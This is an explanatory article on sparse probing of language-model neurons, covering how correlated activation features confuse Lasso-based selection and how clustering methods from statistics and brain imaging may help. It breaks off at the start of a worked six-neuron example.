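# Clustering correlated activation features before sparse probing

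## Sparse probes and the problem of correlated features

A sparse probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text, such as its language or the truth of a statement in it, from a handful of the numbers that a neural network computes while processing the text. Researchers often interpret the selected numbers as the place where the network represents the property. This interpretation is unreliable when many of the numbers rise and fall together, because the fitting procedure can then swap one for another with almost no effect on the probe's predictions. Clustering before probing is a proposed fix that groups the numbers that move together and then selects whole groups.

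### Activations and probes

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Some layers move information between tokens, while feedforward layers, whose units are called neurons, process each token separately. An activation is the value that a neuron, or a coordinate of the residual stream, takes on a particular input. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 14,336 neurons in every feedforward layer.

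Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. Each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which breaks this symmetry. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give this as their reason for running sparse probes on neurons. In the broad sense, a feature is any candidate input to a probe: a neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or a latent from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of many learned directions).

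*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probing formally. The original model turns an input x into an internal representation at layer l, and a separate classifier, the probe, maps that representation to a property z. Training updates only the probe. Linear probes date to Alain and Bengio (2016) and are still used in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses them as a baseline for newer designs, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains them on the residual stream to detect falsehoods in transcripts.

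To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on n labelled examples and records p features for each. This gives a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. The linear model is

y = Xβ + ε

where y holds the labels, ε is noise and β holds one coefficient per feature. The features with non-zero coefficients in the true β form the active set. For yes-or-no labels, coded +1 and −1, the usual choice is the logistic version, which gives example i the score sᵢ = xᵢ·β + b and minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)).

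With 14,336 neurons and, say, 2,000 examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors produce exactly the same predictions, so the data alone cannot single out the true one. Sparsity is the extra assumption that makes the problem look solvable. But a search for the best five neurons in a single layer would have to go through about five billion billion combinations, so in practice people take shortcuts. Gurnee and colleagues list several, among them ranking neurons by the difference between their average activations in the two classes, and ranking them by the size of their coefficients in a probe with an absolute-value penalty. That penalty comes from the Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. The Lasso picks the β that minimises

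(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ sets the price of each unit of coefficient. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the survivors are the selected features. The logistic version replaces the squared error with the logistic loss and keeps the penalty.

### Two neurons that almost agree

Suppose two neurons, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.99, and y equals neuron 1 exactly. A probe with coefficients (1, 0) uses the right neuron, one with (0, 1) uses the wrong neuron, and one with (½, ½) weights them equally. The absolute coefficients sum to 1 in each probe, so the penalty is λ for all three. Their mean squared errors are 0, 0.02 and 0.005, because the difference between the two neurons has variance 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, and halving the difference quarters the variance. Only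 a 0.02 difference in mean squared error separates the right neuron from the wrong one, on an outcome whose variance is 1.

Modest noise can swamp that. Suppose a researcher adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to y, collects 100 examples, and looks for the best fit among all pairs of non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, which again all incur the same penalty. Neuron 1 alone fits best about half the time, a mixture of both about 42% of the time, and neuron 2 alone the remaining 8%. With 1,000 examples, neuron 2 alone almost never fits best, but a mixture still does half the time. If the correlation is 0.999 instead, 1,000 examples give the same odds as 100 did before, because the odds depend on the number of examples multiplied by one minus the correlation.

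Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, show that the Lasso has no unique solution when two predictors are identical, because any split of the combined coefficient between them is also a minimiser. Statisticians had long observed that the Lasso tends to keep one member of a correlated group and drop the rest. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give the first proof they know of. In their set-up, y depends on a hidden variable and on a weaker visible one, and the researcher sees only two equally noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the sample grows and the copies get closer to the original, the Lasso selects one copy and then the weaker variable, and each copy's chance of being the one selected approaches one half. This set-up may describe a language model better than the two-neuron example does, since a concept need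 not coincide with any single neuron.

Refitting on many random halves of the data and keeping the features selected most often can make the problem worse, because interchangeable features split the selections among themselves. With ten such copies, each is selected in about a tenth of the fits. Faletto and Bien simulated ten copies of a hidden variable, each correlated with it at 0.9, and found that the copies ranked below many of the weaker variables, although any one copy would have been a better predictor than any of those.

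High pairwise correlation is the simplest case of collinearity, which is near-exact linear dependence among features. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are independent, and neuron 3 is their sum divided by √2, so that it also has variance 1. Its correlation with each of the others is only 0.71, which few people would worry about. Now let y be the sum of neurons 1 and 2. The true coefficients (1, 1, 0) have a penalty of 2λ, while (0, 0, √2) gives identical predictions with a penalty of 1.41λ. The Lasso therefore selects neuron 3, however many examples the researcher collects. This error comes from the penalty, not from noise as in the two-neuron case.

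Some of this correlation comes from the model and some from the researcher's choice of examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, very few of the random tokens will be names of non-politicians, so a neuron for "person" and a neuron for "politician" fire on nearly the same examples. If every example is somebody's name, the probe cannot separate "politician" from "anything political". Choosing better negative examples can separate such features and takes less effort than any statistical remedy, but it doesn't help with neurons that the model uses redundantly.

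### Four goals

How much any of this matters depends on what the probe is for, and there are four goals that people often run together. Good prediction means that the fitted Xβ is close to the true one. Screening means that the selected set contains the whole active set, possibly with some false positives. Exact selection means that the selected set equals the active set. Group selection asks only for the right groups, those with at least one active member. In the two-neuron example, with the pair counted as one group, they come apart like this:

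| Features selected | Good prediction | Screening | Exact selection | Right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neuron 2 | yes, error 0.02 | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | no | yes |

Prediction is the least demanding goal. Bühlmann (2012), in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models*, reviews a bound on the Lasso's prediction error that requires no condition on the correlations, though the bound shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. Dalalyan, Hebiri and Lederer (2014), in *On the prediction performance of the Lasso*, show that prediction can be nearly optimal even with highly correlated features if λ is chosen to account for the correlation. Moderate correlation can be worse, and they construct moderately correlated cases where the Lasso predicts poorly at every λ. So a probe's accuracy on held-out text is very weak evidence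 that it found neuron 1 rather than neuron 2.

Screening also requires the true coefficients to be large enough to detect (the beta-min condition) and the compatibility constant not to be too small. This constant is near zero when different sparse probes give almost the same predictions. Exact selection additionally requires the much stronger irrepresentable condition. Roughly, when an inactive feature is regressed on the active ones and each resulting coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding entry of the true β, the sum must be below 1 in absolute value. Neuron 2 in the first example narrowly meets the condition at 0.99, while Neuron 3 in the second fails it at 1.41. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) still describes the condition as sufficient and "essentially necessary", so it can't be avoided by choosing a different λ. Bühlmann adds that nobody can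 check it in practice, because that requires knowing the active set, and suggests that the last S in "Lasso" should stand for "screening" instead of "selection".

Group selection is more reliable than selecting individual features, but it can't distinguish between features in the same group. In *Correlated variables in regression*, Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012) state that their aim is screening, and they select either every variable in a cluster or none. They accept more false positives to avoid missing an active variable. This is useful for someone who wants a complete list of candidate neurons, but may not be for someone who needs to know which neuron to edit.

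### Information a model carries and information it uses

Even if selection were exact, the language model might not use the selected features, because they are the active set of a regression of a label on activations, which the model never computes. A probe may be able to predict a concept from a feature that the model's output does not depend on. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing and describes two experiments that support this view. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the model's task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. Removing a property that was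 easy to probe did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

Sometimes it is enough to know that a model's activations carry certain information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of speaker identity in a speech model, where the privacy worry is simply that someone could extract it. But a claim about which features drive a behaviour needs an intervention, which means changing a feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

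In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, while it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder latents by how closely each aligned with a truth probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 on each list had 12 latents in common, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing latents that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller in a robustness check that removed 23 latents in each of five resamplings, where removing shared latents flipped 10.5% of answers and removing probe-only latents flipped 5.9%. Still,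 the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which latents the model was using.

Redundancy makes the intervention hard to interpret too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions drastically on most prompts, but removing any one did almost nothing. A researcher whose probe had picked out one of the six, and who switched it off as a check, would have concluded that it played no part. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons by how often they influenced the same predictions, not by the correlation of their activations, so this is evidence of redundancy more than of collinearity. Still, the group looks like a better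 unit than the neuron in a case like this.

The question is whether clustering correlated features and selecting whole clusters identifies the features behind a concept or behaviour more reliably than selecting features one at a time. Some researchers would keep probing individual neurons, encouraged by results such as those of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). In Shilov and colleagues' summary, that paper found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse and faithful as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder latents on a grammatical task. Bühlmann and colleagues would cluster first, then run either a Lasso on the average of each cluster or a group Lasso, which keeps or drops each cluster whole. Others would replace neurons with learned directions before selecting anything.

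## The case for probing individual neurons directly

A single neuron is easier to study than a cluster of forty. A researcher can read the texts on which it fires most strongly, work out which output words it makes more likely, and set it to zero to see which predictions get worse. A probe with thousands of coefficients can also memorise its training examples or piece a property together from weak cues, which a probe with one coefficient and an intercept can hardly do. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat a single-neuron probe's accuracy on new text as more reliable evidence that the model represents and uses the property. Choosing one neuron out of thousands is also a form of fitting, but testing on held-out text guards against most of the risk.

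They also checked whether neurons are a sensible unit to probe. In four early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, they compared the 50 neurons that best detected a compound word with the 50 best coordinates after mixing all the neurons with a random matrix. The neurons were better detectors, as one would expect if the model uses individual neurons for some of its computation.

### How k-sparse probing works

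A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one for each combination of model, layer and concept, in roughly these steps:

1. Run the model on labelled text and record every neuron in a feedforward layer, just after its nonlinear function. If the concept describes a whole passage, such as its language, average each neuron over the passage.
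2. Rank the neurons by the difference between their average activations in the two classes, and keep the top 1,024. This is only to save computing time.
3. Choose k of those neurons.
4. Fit a fresh logistic regression on the chosen k, and compute its F1 score on held-out text. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the true examples and raises few false alarms.
5. Repeat for other values of k, to see how many neurons the concept needs.

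For the third step, they added two methods to the usual shortcuts. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients, and refits on them, repeating this with fewer neurons each round, in their case from 256 down to one. Refitting matters because a neuron's coefficient depends on which other neurons are in the probe. But a dropped neuron is never added back, so small differences in an early round can determine which of two near-duplicate neurons is kept.

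Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons. It fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it, with at most k non-zero coefficients. The solver gradually raises a lower bound on the loss that any set could achieve, and stops when the loss of the best set it has found matches the bound. To make this feasible, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the top 50 neurons in the second step and limited the solver to one minute, which was often too short for larger k.

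Proving that a probe is optimal doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary choices. In the noisy two-neuron case, the single-neuron probe that best fits a sample of 100 examples uses neuron 2 about 24% of the time. A proof of optimality would still be correct for those samples, because neuron 2 does fit them better.

Averaged over models and concepts, with each concept probed at its best layer, the selection methods compare like this:

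| Way of choosing neurons | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in class averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Absolute-value penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Apart from random choice, the methods for choosing neurons are within two points of each other in accuracy. Someone who favours neuron probing can read this as robustness to the choice of method. But the methods may have chosen different neurons, which we would expect to score similarly if many neurons are interchangeable.

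### What the probes found in 2023

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models for over 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages, and the occupations of people named in the text. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The seven models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, so even the largest was far smaller than the leading models of the time.

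In the early layers, many single neurons almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "social security" from phrases that contained only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. These phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to only one context, such as French text, code in the language Go, or patent documents. Intervening on these neurons gave independent support for the probing result. Setting a single French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, increased the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left the loss on other languages nearly unchanged. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron increased the loss by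 only 0.2%. The single neuron was therefore a good unit for intervention in the small model, but much less so in the large one.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but some concepts seemed to split up as models grew. For athletes, Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, and only one of them fires for any given athlete. Clustering by correlation would therefore not group these neurons, but a probe with k = 5 can select them together.

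Gurnee and colleagues raise substantial cautions about their own results. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. Neurons that predicted facts about people, such as gender or occupation, had little effect when the researchers removed them one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model had computed the fact earlier, or that other neurons made up for the loss. They also warn that searching for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. To find these, they suggest removing the selected neurons and probing again, which lists substitutes with little extra work and no clustering.

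### Sharing the weight between correlated neurons

An older method tries to handle redundancy inside the probe. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied recurrent networks, the main design for language before transformers. They trained a probe to label each word by minimising

−Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where lᵢ is the label of word i, θ holds the probe's weights, and ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. This pair of penalties is the elastic net. The first penalty produces zeros, as in the Lasso, and the second one keeps correlated neurons together.

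To see why, suppose two identical neurons need a combined weight of 1. The absolute-value penalty is λ₁ however they split it. The squared penalty is λ₂ if one neuron has all the weight, but only λ₂/2 if each has half, so the even split is best. When the neurons differ slightly, the squared penalty has to compete with the fit. In the two-neuron example, with correlation ρ, unlimited data, squared error and no absolute-value penalty, the solution satisfies

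β₁ + β₂ = (1 + ρ) / (1 + ρ + λ₂)

β₁ − β₂ = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + λ₂)

With ρ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 0.1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.43, although only neuron 1 is in the true model. At λ₂ = 0.001, they are 0.95 and 0.05. Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 0.00001, which would move almost no weight in this example. The comparison is rough, since their loss function and activation scale were different. But gradient descent may cause more of the weight sharing in their probes than the penalty does, because near-identical neurons receive near-identical updates during training.

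They then ranked the neurons. For each label, they took the neurons with the largest absolute weights until these made up a small percentage of the total absolute weight. They raised the percentage step by step, adding new neurons to the list as they appeared. If ten copies of a neuron split a weight of 1 equally, each has a weight of 0.1 and ranks below a single neuron with a weight of 0.2. Faletto and Bien found the same vote-splitting when they refitted the Lasso on random halves of the data.

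Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe for English part-of-speech tagging on activations from a translation network, and it was 93.5% accurate. With all but the top-ranked 20% of neurons set to zero, its accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 21.5% when only the bottom 20% were kept. New probes trained on each subset differed much less, reaching 91.2% with the top 20% and 87.2% with the bottom 20%. The ranking identifies the neurons that one particular probe relied on, but it isn't evidence of strong localisation, because a probe without access to those neurons could do nearly as well.

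Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied the method to four larger models, including the transformers BERT and XLNet, in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They chose the penalties automatically, using a score that rises with the accuracy gap between top and bottom neurons and falls with any accuracy lost to the penalties. They then looked for a minimal set of neurons by adding 1% at a time, retraining, and stopping when accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all of them. Labelling each word's syntactic role, a harder task, required 1,500.

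Durrani and colleagues' best evidence for small probes comes from a control task, in which every word has a random label that a probe can only memorise. In BERT, the gap between real and control accuracy was 14 points with all the neurons and 32 points with the selected 400, so the smaller probe memorised less. It is less clear that it used the right neurons. On the syntax task, the top 20% of BERT's neurons gave 75.1% accuracy without retraining, and a random 20% gave 71.1%. They attribute this small difference to redundancy.

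### About ten neurons for grammaticality

Researchers still select neurons this way, for instance to predict when a model will hallucinate. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books, and made ungrammatical versions of most of them by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence in six open models with one to nine billion parameters.

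The main probes use every coordinate of one layer and a squared penalty. On BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, these probes preferred the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. Choosing the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability was correct in 75% to 80% of pairs. BLiMP's errors are subtler than shuffled words, so the probes had learned more than how to detect artificially corrupted sentences.

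To find out how many neurons a grammaticality probe needs, Wang and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and ran a logistic Lasso, adjusting λ until a target share of coefficients was non-zero. They tried four targets, from 0.5% down to 0.01% (about ten neurons). They then fitted a new probe to the selected neurons, using a squared penalty, and compared it with probes on 30 random subsets of the same size. The ten-neuron probes still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on random subsets also did better than chance, but fell further behind as the subsets shrank. The selected neurons came from many layers, especially the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over most layers, that a few neurons carry an outsized share of it, and that grammaticality can "potentially be localized to a handful of neurons".

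This design seems to justify the first two conclusions, but the third is weaker. These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues decline to call neurons because of the stream's rotational symmetry. Since each layer only adds to the stream, a coordinate often has nearly the same value as it had in the layer before, so joining all the layers gives the Lasso many near-duplicates to choose from. Beating random subsets shows that the ten are better than average, but not that they are special. A tougher test would be to delete the ten, run the Lasso again, and measure how much worse the next ten are.

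### Prediction under strong correlation

The best statistical argument for leaving the neurons unclustered is the Lasso's good prediction under strong correlation. The bound that needs no condition on the correlations takes only a few lines to derive. Let β̂ be the Lasso's solution. It minimises the objective, so the objective is no higher at β̂ than at the true β. Substituting y = Xβ + ε and rearranging gives

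(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β)‖² ≤ (2/n) εᵀX(β̂ − β) + λ‖β‖₁ − λ‖β̂‖₁

Now suppose λ is at least (2/n)|εᵀXⱼ| for every feature j, where Xⱼ is that feature's column, so that the penalty outweighs the chance overlap between the noise and any one feature. Then the first term on the right is at most λ‖β̂ − β‖₁, which is at most λ‖β̂‖₁ + λ‖β‖₁. The β̂ terms cancel, which leaves

(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β)‖² ≤ 2λ‖β‖₁

Correlations can even help, because near-copies overlap with the noise in nearly the same way, so a smaller λ is enough. Hebiri and Lederer (2012) show in *How Correlations Influence Lasso Prediction* that if the p columns of X include only v distinct ones, the required λ depends on log v instead of log p. For 14,336 neurons in 100 sets of exact copies, this lowers both λ and the bound by about 21% if the bound is to hold with 95% probability. For prediction, the Lasso therefore provides this benefit of clustering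 without anyone having to find the clusters.

In Hebiri and Lederer's simulations with 20 examples and 40 features, four of them active, the average squared error, summed over the examples, fell from 3.17 for uncorrelated features to 2.37 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.77 at 0.99. The best penalty strength, λ, fell from 3.60 to 0.69. When they added 39 noisy copies of each of the 40 features, the lowest achievable error hardly changed. These figures use the best λ for each dataset, which they could find only because they knew the true coefficients, though they expect cross-validation to choose a suitable λ in practice. The exception was a simulation with three times the noise, where the error was 3.80 without correlation and more than 6 with it. They could not explain the low figure.

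The argument is weaker for moderate correlation. In a counterexample from Dalalyan and colleagues, every pair of features has a correlation of either 0.5 or 0, and only two features are active. For any λ, the mean squared prediction error is at least 1/(2√(2n)) with probability at least one half. With 2,000 examples, that is about 0.008, while a regression on the two active features alone would have an error of about 0.001. Their guarantees for strongly correlated features can also have strict conditions. One gives a near-optimal rate if every inactive feature is within about 1/√n of some combination of the active ones. With 2,000 examples, a near-copy of a single active neuron would need a correlation above 0.999 with that neuron to meet this condition.

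Clustering also requires the researcher to choose a similarity measure, a merging threshold, and a body of text on which to compute the correlations, and each choice can change the clusters. For example, the neurons for "person" and "politician" could merge on one dataset but not on another. A plain sparse probe also depends on its examples, but otherwise the researcher has little more than λ or k to set.

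Clustering can also hurt a probe when each cluster has one strong active neuron and the rest are bystanders. The average of ten neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.5 captures only 55% of the variance of any one of them, so the rest of the active neuron's signal becomes noise in a Lasso on cluster averages. A group Lasso estimates ten coefficients when only one is needed. The plain Lasso can easily find the active neuron, because with 100 examples and the noise used earlier, a bystander almost never fits better. At a correlation of 0.99, clustering has the advantage, because the average keeps 99% of the variance and each bystander has a 24% chance of fitting better than the active neuron.

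Of the four goals, this defence mainly supports good prediction. Hebiri and Lederer say that correlations are "surely problematic" for estimating coefficients and selecting variables, and Dalalyan and colleagues do not address selection. If each cluster had one strong neuron, the defence would also support screening and even exact selection, but only at moderate correlations, and a probe's accuracy can't show whether a model's neurons are arranged that way. Accuracy is some evidence that the probe has found the right group when the likely substitutes are near-copies of the active neuron. It is much weaker evidence when a substitute can be a combination of several active neurons, like the neuron that was the scaled sum of two others. That neuron had a correlation of 0.71 with each of the two, so it could easily be placed in a different cluster from them.

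## The case for clustering features first

The alternative to probing individual neurons is to group features that the data cannot separate, then select or reject each group as a whole. Bühlmann and colleagues form the groups without using the labels. Because their aim is screening, they compare methods by the share of the active set each finds for a given number of selected features.

The extra false positives do little harm when selection is only the first stage of a study. If a researcher plans to switch off each selected neuron to test its effect, a false positive wastes some computing time, but a relevant neuron left off the list is never tested.

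Clustering correlated features is an older idea than language models. Genes in the same biological pathway have highly correlated expression levels, and by about 2000 statisticians were grouping these genes to fit regressions. Bühlmann and colleagues added a clustering criterion that targets near-linear dependence, the cause of the problem, and analyzed when selecting clusters works better than the plain Lasso.

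### Clustered selection in brain imaging

Researchers who study the brain met the same difficulty. Functional MRI records activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, but a study typically has only a few hundred images, and neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated. Varoquaux, Gramfort and Thirion (2012), in *Small-sample brain mapping*, combined clustering with repeated random fits to find the voxels involved in a task. Their method, the randomised Ward lasso, repeats these steps 200 times:

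1. Draw a random 75% of the images.
2. Multiply each voxel's values by either 1 or 0.5, at random.
3. Merge neighbouring voxels into a set number of clusters with Ward's method, which looks for merges that add little variance within clusters. Replace each cluster with its average.
4. Fit a Lasso to the averages.
5. Give every voxel the coefficient of its cluster.

A voxel's score is the share of runs in which its coefficient was not zero. The clusters change from run to run, so a voxel at the edge of an active region is grouped with active neighbours in some runs but not in others. The scores can therefore outline regions smaller than a typical cluster.

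Varoquaux and colleagues tested this on simulated images of 2,048 pixels, of which 64 were active and lay in evenly spaced patches. They blurred the images to correlate neighbouring pixels, and used 128 or 256 examples. A Lasso would have needed about 1,000 examples to recover the active pixels even if the pixels had been uncorrelated. With patches of eight or more pixels and a blur about one pixel wide, their method recovered the active pixels better than the elastic net, the same random refitting without clusters, or a separate test of each pixel. Under a heavy blur, every method failed on small patches, and testing each pixel separately worked best on large ones.

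Randomly changing clusters computed from pure noise led to better recovery than one fixed clustering of the real data, and re-clustering random portions of the data led to the best recovery. Some of the gain therefore came from averaging over many partitions rather than from finding the right one, and clustering only once would miss that part.

Varoquaux and colleagues also used two real datasets. In one, 17 people accepted or rejected gambles, which gave 816 images of about 26,000 voxels each. In the other, five people looked at objects such as faces and houses, with about 30,000 voxels per image. Nobody knows the true active voxels in either dataset, so for the object data they trained a new classifier on the voxels their method ranked highest and tested it on sessions left out of the ranking. Over six pairs of objects, it predicted significantly better than a classifier trained on voxels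 chosen by testing each one separately, and better than several whole-brain classifiers. This is good evidence that clustering helps prediction, but only indirect evidence that it found the right voxels.

In *Spatially relaxed inference on high-dimensional linear models*, Chevalier, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) turned this approach into a method with a formal guarantee. The method limits the probability of selecting any voxel further than a distance δ from every active one, where δ is the diameter of the largest cluster. They criticise methods that rely on a single clustering, because the data rarely determine the clusters and a different partition could give a different answer. Their guarantee requires voxels within δ of each other to have non-negative correlations and coefficients that do not differ in sign.

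Language models lack the spatial structure that makes those assumptions plausible. Shuffling the neurons of a feedforward layer, along with their weights, does not change what the model computes, so a neuron's position in the layer carries no information. A method that clusters neurons has to rely on their activations alone.

### Merging by canonical correlation

Bühlmann and colleagues measure the similarity of two groups of features, A and B, by their canonical correlation:

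ρ(A, B) = max over u and v of corr(X_A u, X_B v)

Here X_A holds the features in A, and u and v are any two sets of weights. For two single features, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of their correlation. For larger groups, it also detects dependence that no pair of features shows. The neuron that is the scaled sum of two others has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, but a canonical correlation of 1 with the two together.

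A partition of the features has τ-separation if no two of its clusters have a canonical correlation above the threshold τ. Putting every feature into one cluster always qualifies, but is useless for selection. The researcher wants the finest partition that qualifies, and a simple procedure finds it:

1. Start with every feature in its own cluster.
2. Merge the two clusters with the highest canonical correlation.
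3. Repeat until no two clusters have a canonical correlation above τ.

Bühlmann and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure always finds the one finest valid partition, although greedy procedures often give poor results because they can't undo an early merge. Adding features to a group can't lower its canonical correlation with another group, since the old weights remain available. Suppose the procedure is about to merge two clusters whose canonical correlation is above τ. If a partition put them in different clusters G and H, then G and H would also have a canonical correlation above τ, and the partition would not be valid. Every valid partition must therefore keep the two together, so the procedure never makes a merge that it would need to undo. This partly answers the criticism from Chevalier and colleagues, because the partition is unique given τ and the data, although new data could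 still change it.

To choose τ, Bühlmann and colleagues merge clusters until only one remains, recording the highest canonical correlation between any two clusters after each merge. This correlation can rise after a merge because larger clusters allow more combinations of features. They choose the partition with the lowest value, excluding the final single cluster. In a gene-expression dataset with 1,000 genes and 71 samples, the lowest value was still about 0.97, so even the best partition had two clusters that were nearly dependent.

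Small samples make this worse because they inflate estimates of canonical correlation. Two unrelated groups of 100 Gaussian features each would have a sample canonical correlation of exactly 1 with fewer than 200 examples, about 0.6 with 1,000, and about 0.06 with 100,000.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the procedure recovers exactly the true clusters from a sample with high probability. It assumes independent Gaussian examples and uses an error margin Δ, which grows with the number of clusters and their size and shrinks with the number of examples. The canonical correlation between any two true clusters must be below τ − Δ. However a true cluster is split, at least two of the pieces must have a canonical correlation above τ + Δ. For 1,000 clusters of ten features each and a probability of 99%, Δ is 1.3 with 2,000 examples, which is too large to be useful because no correlation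 exceeds 1. With a million examples, Δ is 0.04.

The more common alternative is ordinary hierarchical clustering, with 1 − |correlation| as the distance between features. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023) describes this as the standard way to define groups of genetic variants, and *Emergent Specialization* (2025) applies the same distance to neurons that affect a language model's predictions of rare words. Bühlmann and colleagues use this distance with average linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the average over all pairs with one member from each. They stop merging just before the largest jump in distance.

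Ordinary clustering needs much less data, since the error in an estimated correlation between two features is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 with 2,000 examples. Bühlmann and colleagues note that, given enough data, it finds the true clusters if every correlation within a cluster is higher than every correlation between clusters. But it uses only pairwise correlations, and its automatic cut can fail badly, as when it left one very large cluster in the gene data.

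### Selecting clusters with a Lasso

Once the clusters are fixed, Bühlmann and colleagues offer two ways to select among them. The cluster representative Lasso (CRL) replaces each cluster with the average of its members and picks the γ that minimises

(1/n)‖y − X̄γ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

where X̄ has one column per cluster. If a cluster's entry in γ is not zero, all its members count as selected. Taking the average reduces thousands of features to perhaps hundreds of inputs with weaker correlations, but it can lose signal, most obviously when active members have coefficients of opposite sign and cancel.

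The cluster group Lasso (CGL) keeps a separate coefficient for every feature and minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σᵣ √mᵣ · ‖Xᵣβᵣ‖/√n

where Xᵣ holds the mᵣ features of cluster r, βᵣ holds their coefficients, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. For standardised features, ‖Xᵣβᵣ‖/√n is the standard deviation of the cluster's contribution to the prediction. This penalty isn't squared, so it can push a whole cluster to zero in the way that the Lasso does with a single coefficient. The factor √mᵣ compensates for size, because a cluster of m unrelated features can fit noise with a contribution proportional to √m.

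The usual group Lasso penalises the coefficients, through √mᵣ · ‖βᵣ‖. This works badly inside a tight cluster, where the size of the coefficients is a poor guide to the size of the contribution. For two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, a contribution with standard deviation 1 requires coefficients of about 0.5 and 0.5 if it follows their sum, but 7.1 and −7.1 if it follows their difference. The usual penalty would be 14 times as high for the difference, while the CGL penalty is the same for both. Replacing the two neurons with their sum and difference also would not change which clusters CGL selects. This makes sense when the cluster is the unit of selection, since whether it is selected should not depend on the order or scaling of its contents.

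A drawback of CGL is that it uses the difference between two near-copies as readily as their sum, even though the difference may be mostly noise. When a cluster has at least as many linearly independent members as there are examples, CGL can fit the labels perfectly with that cluster alone, so Bühlmann and colleagues advise against using it for such clusters. CRL works much better with very large clusters, but CGL is more widely applicable with smaller ones because it does not depend on the signs of the coefficients.

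### Six neurons in three clusters

A small example shows the whole procedure. Suppose that six standardised neurons have these correlations, and that there are enough examples to estimate them exactly:

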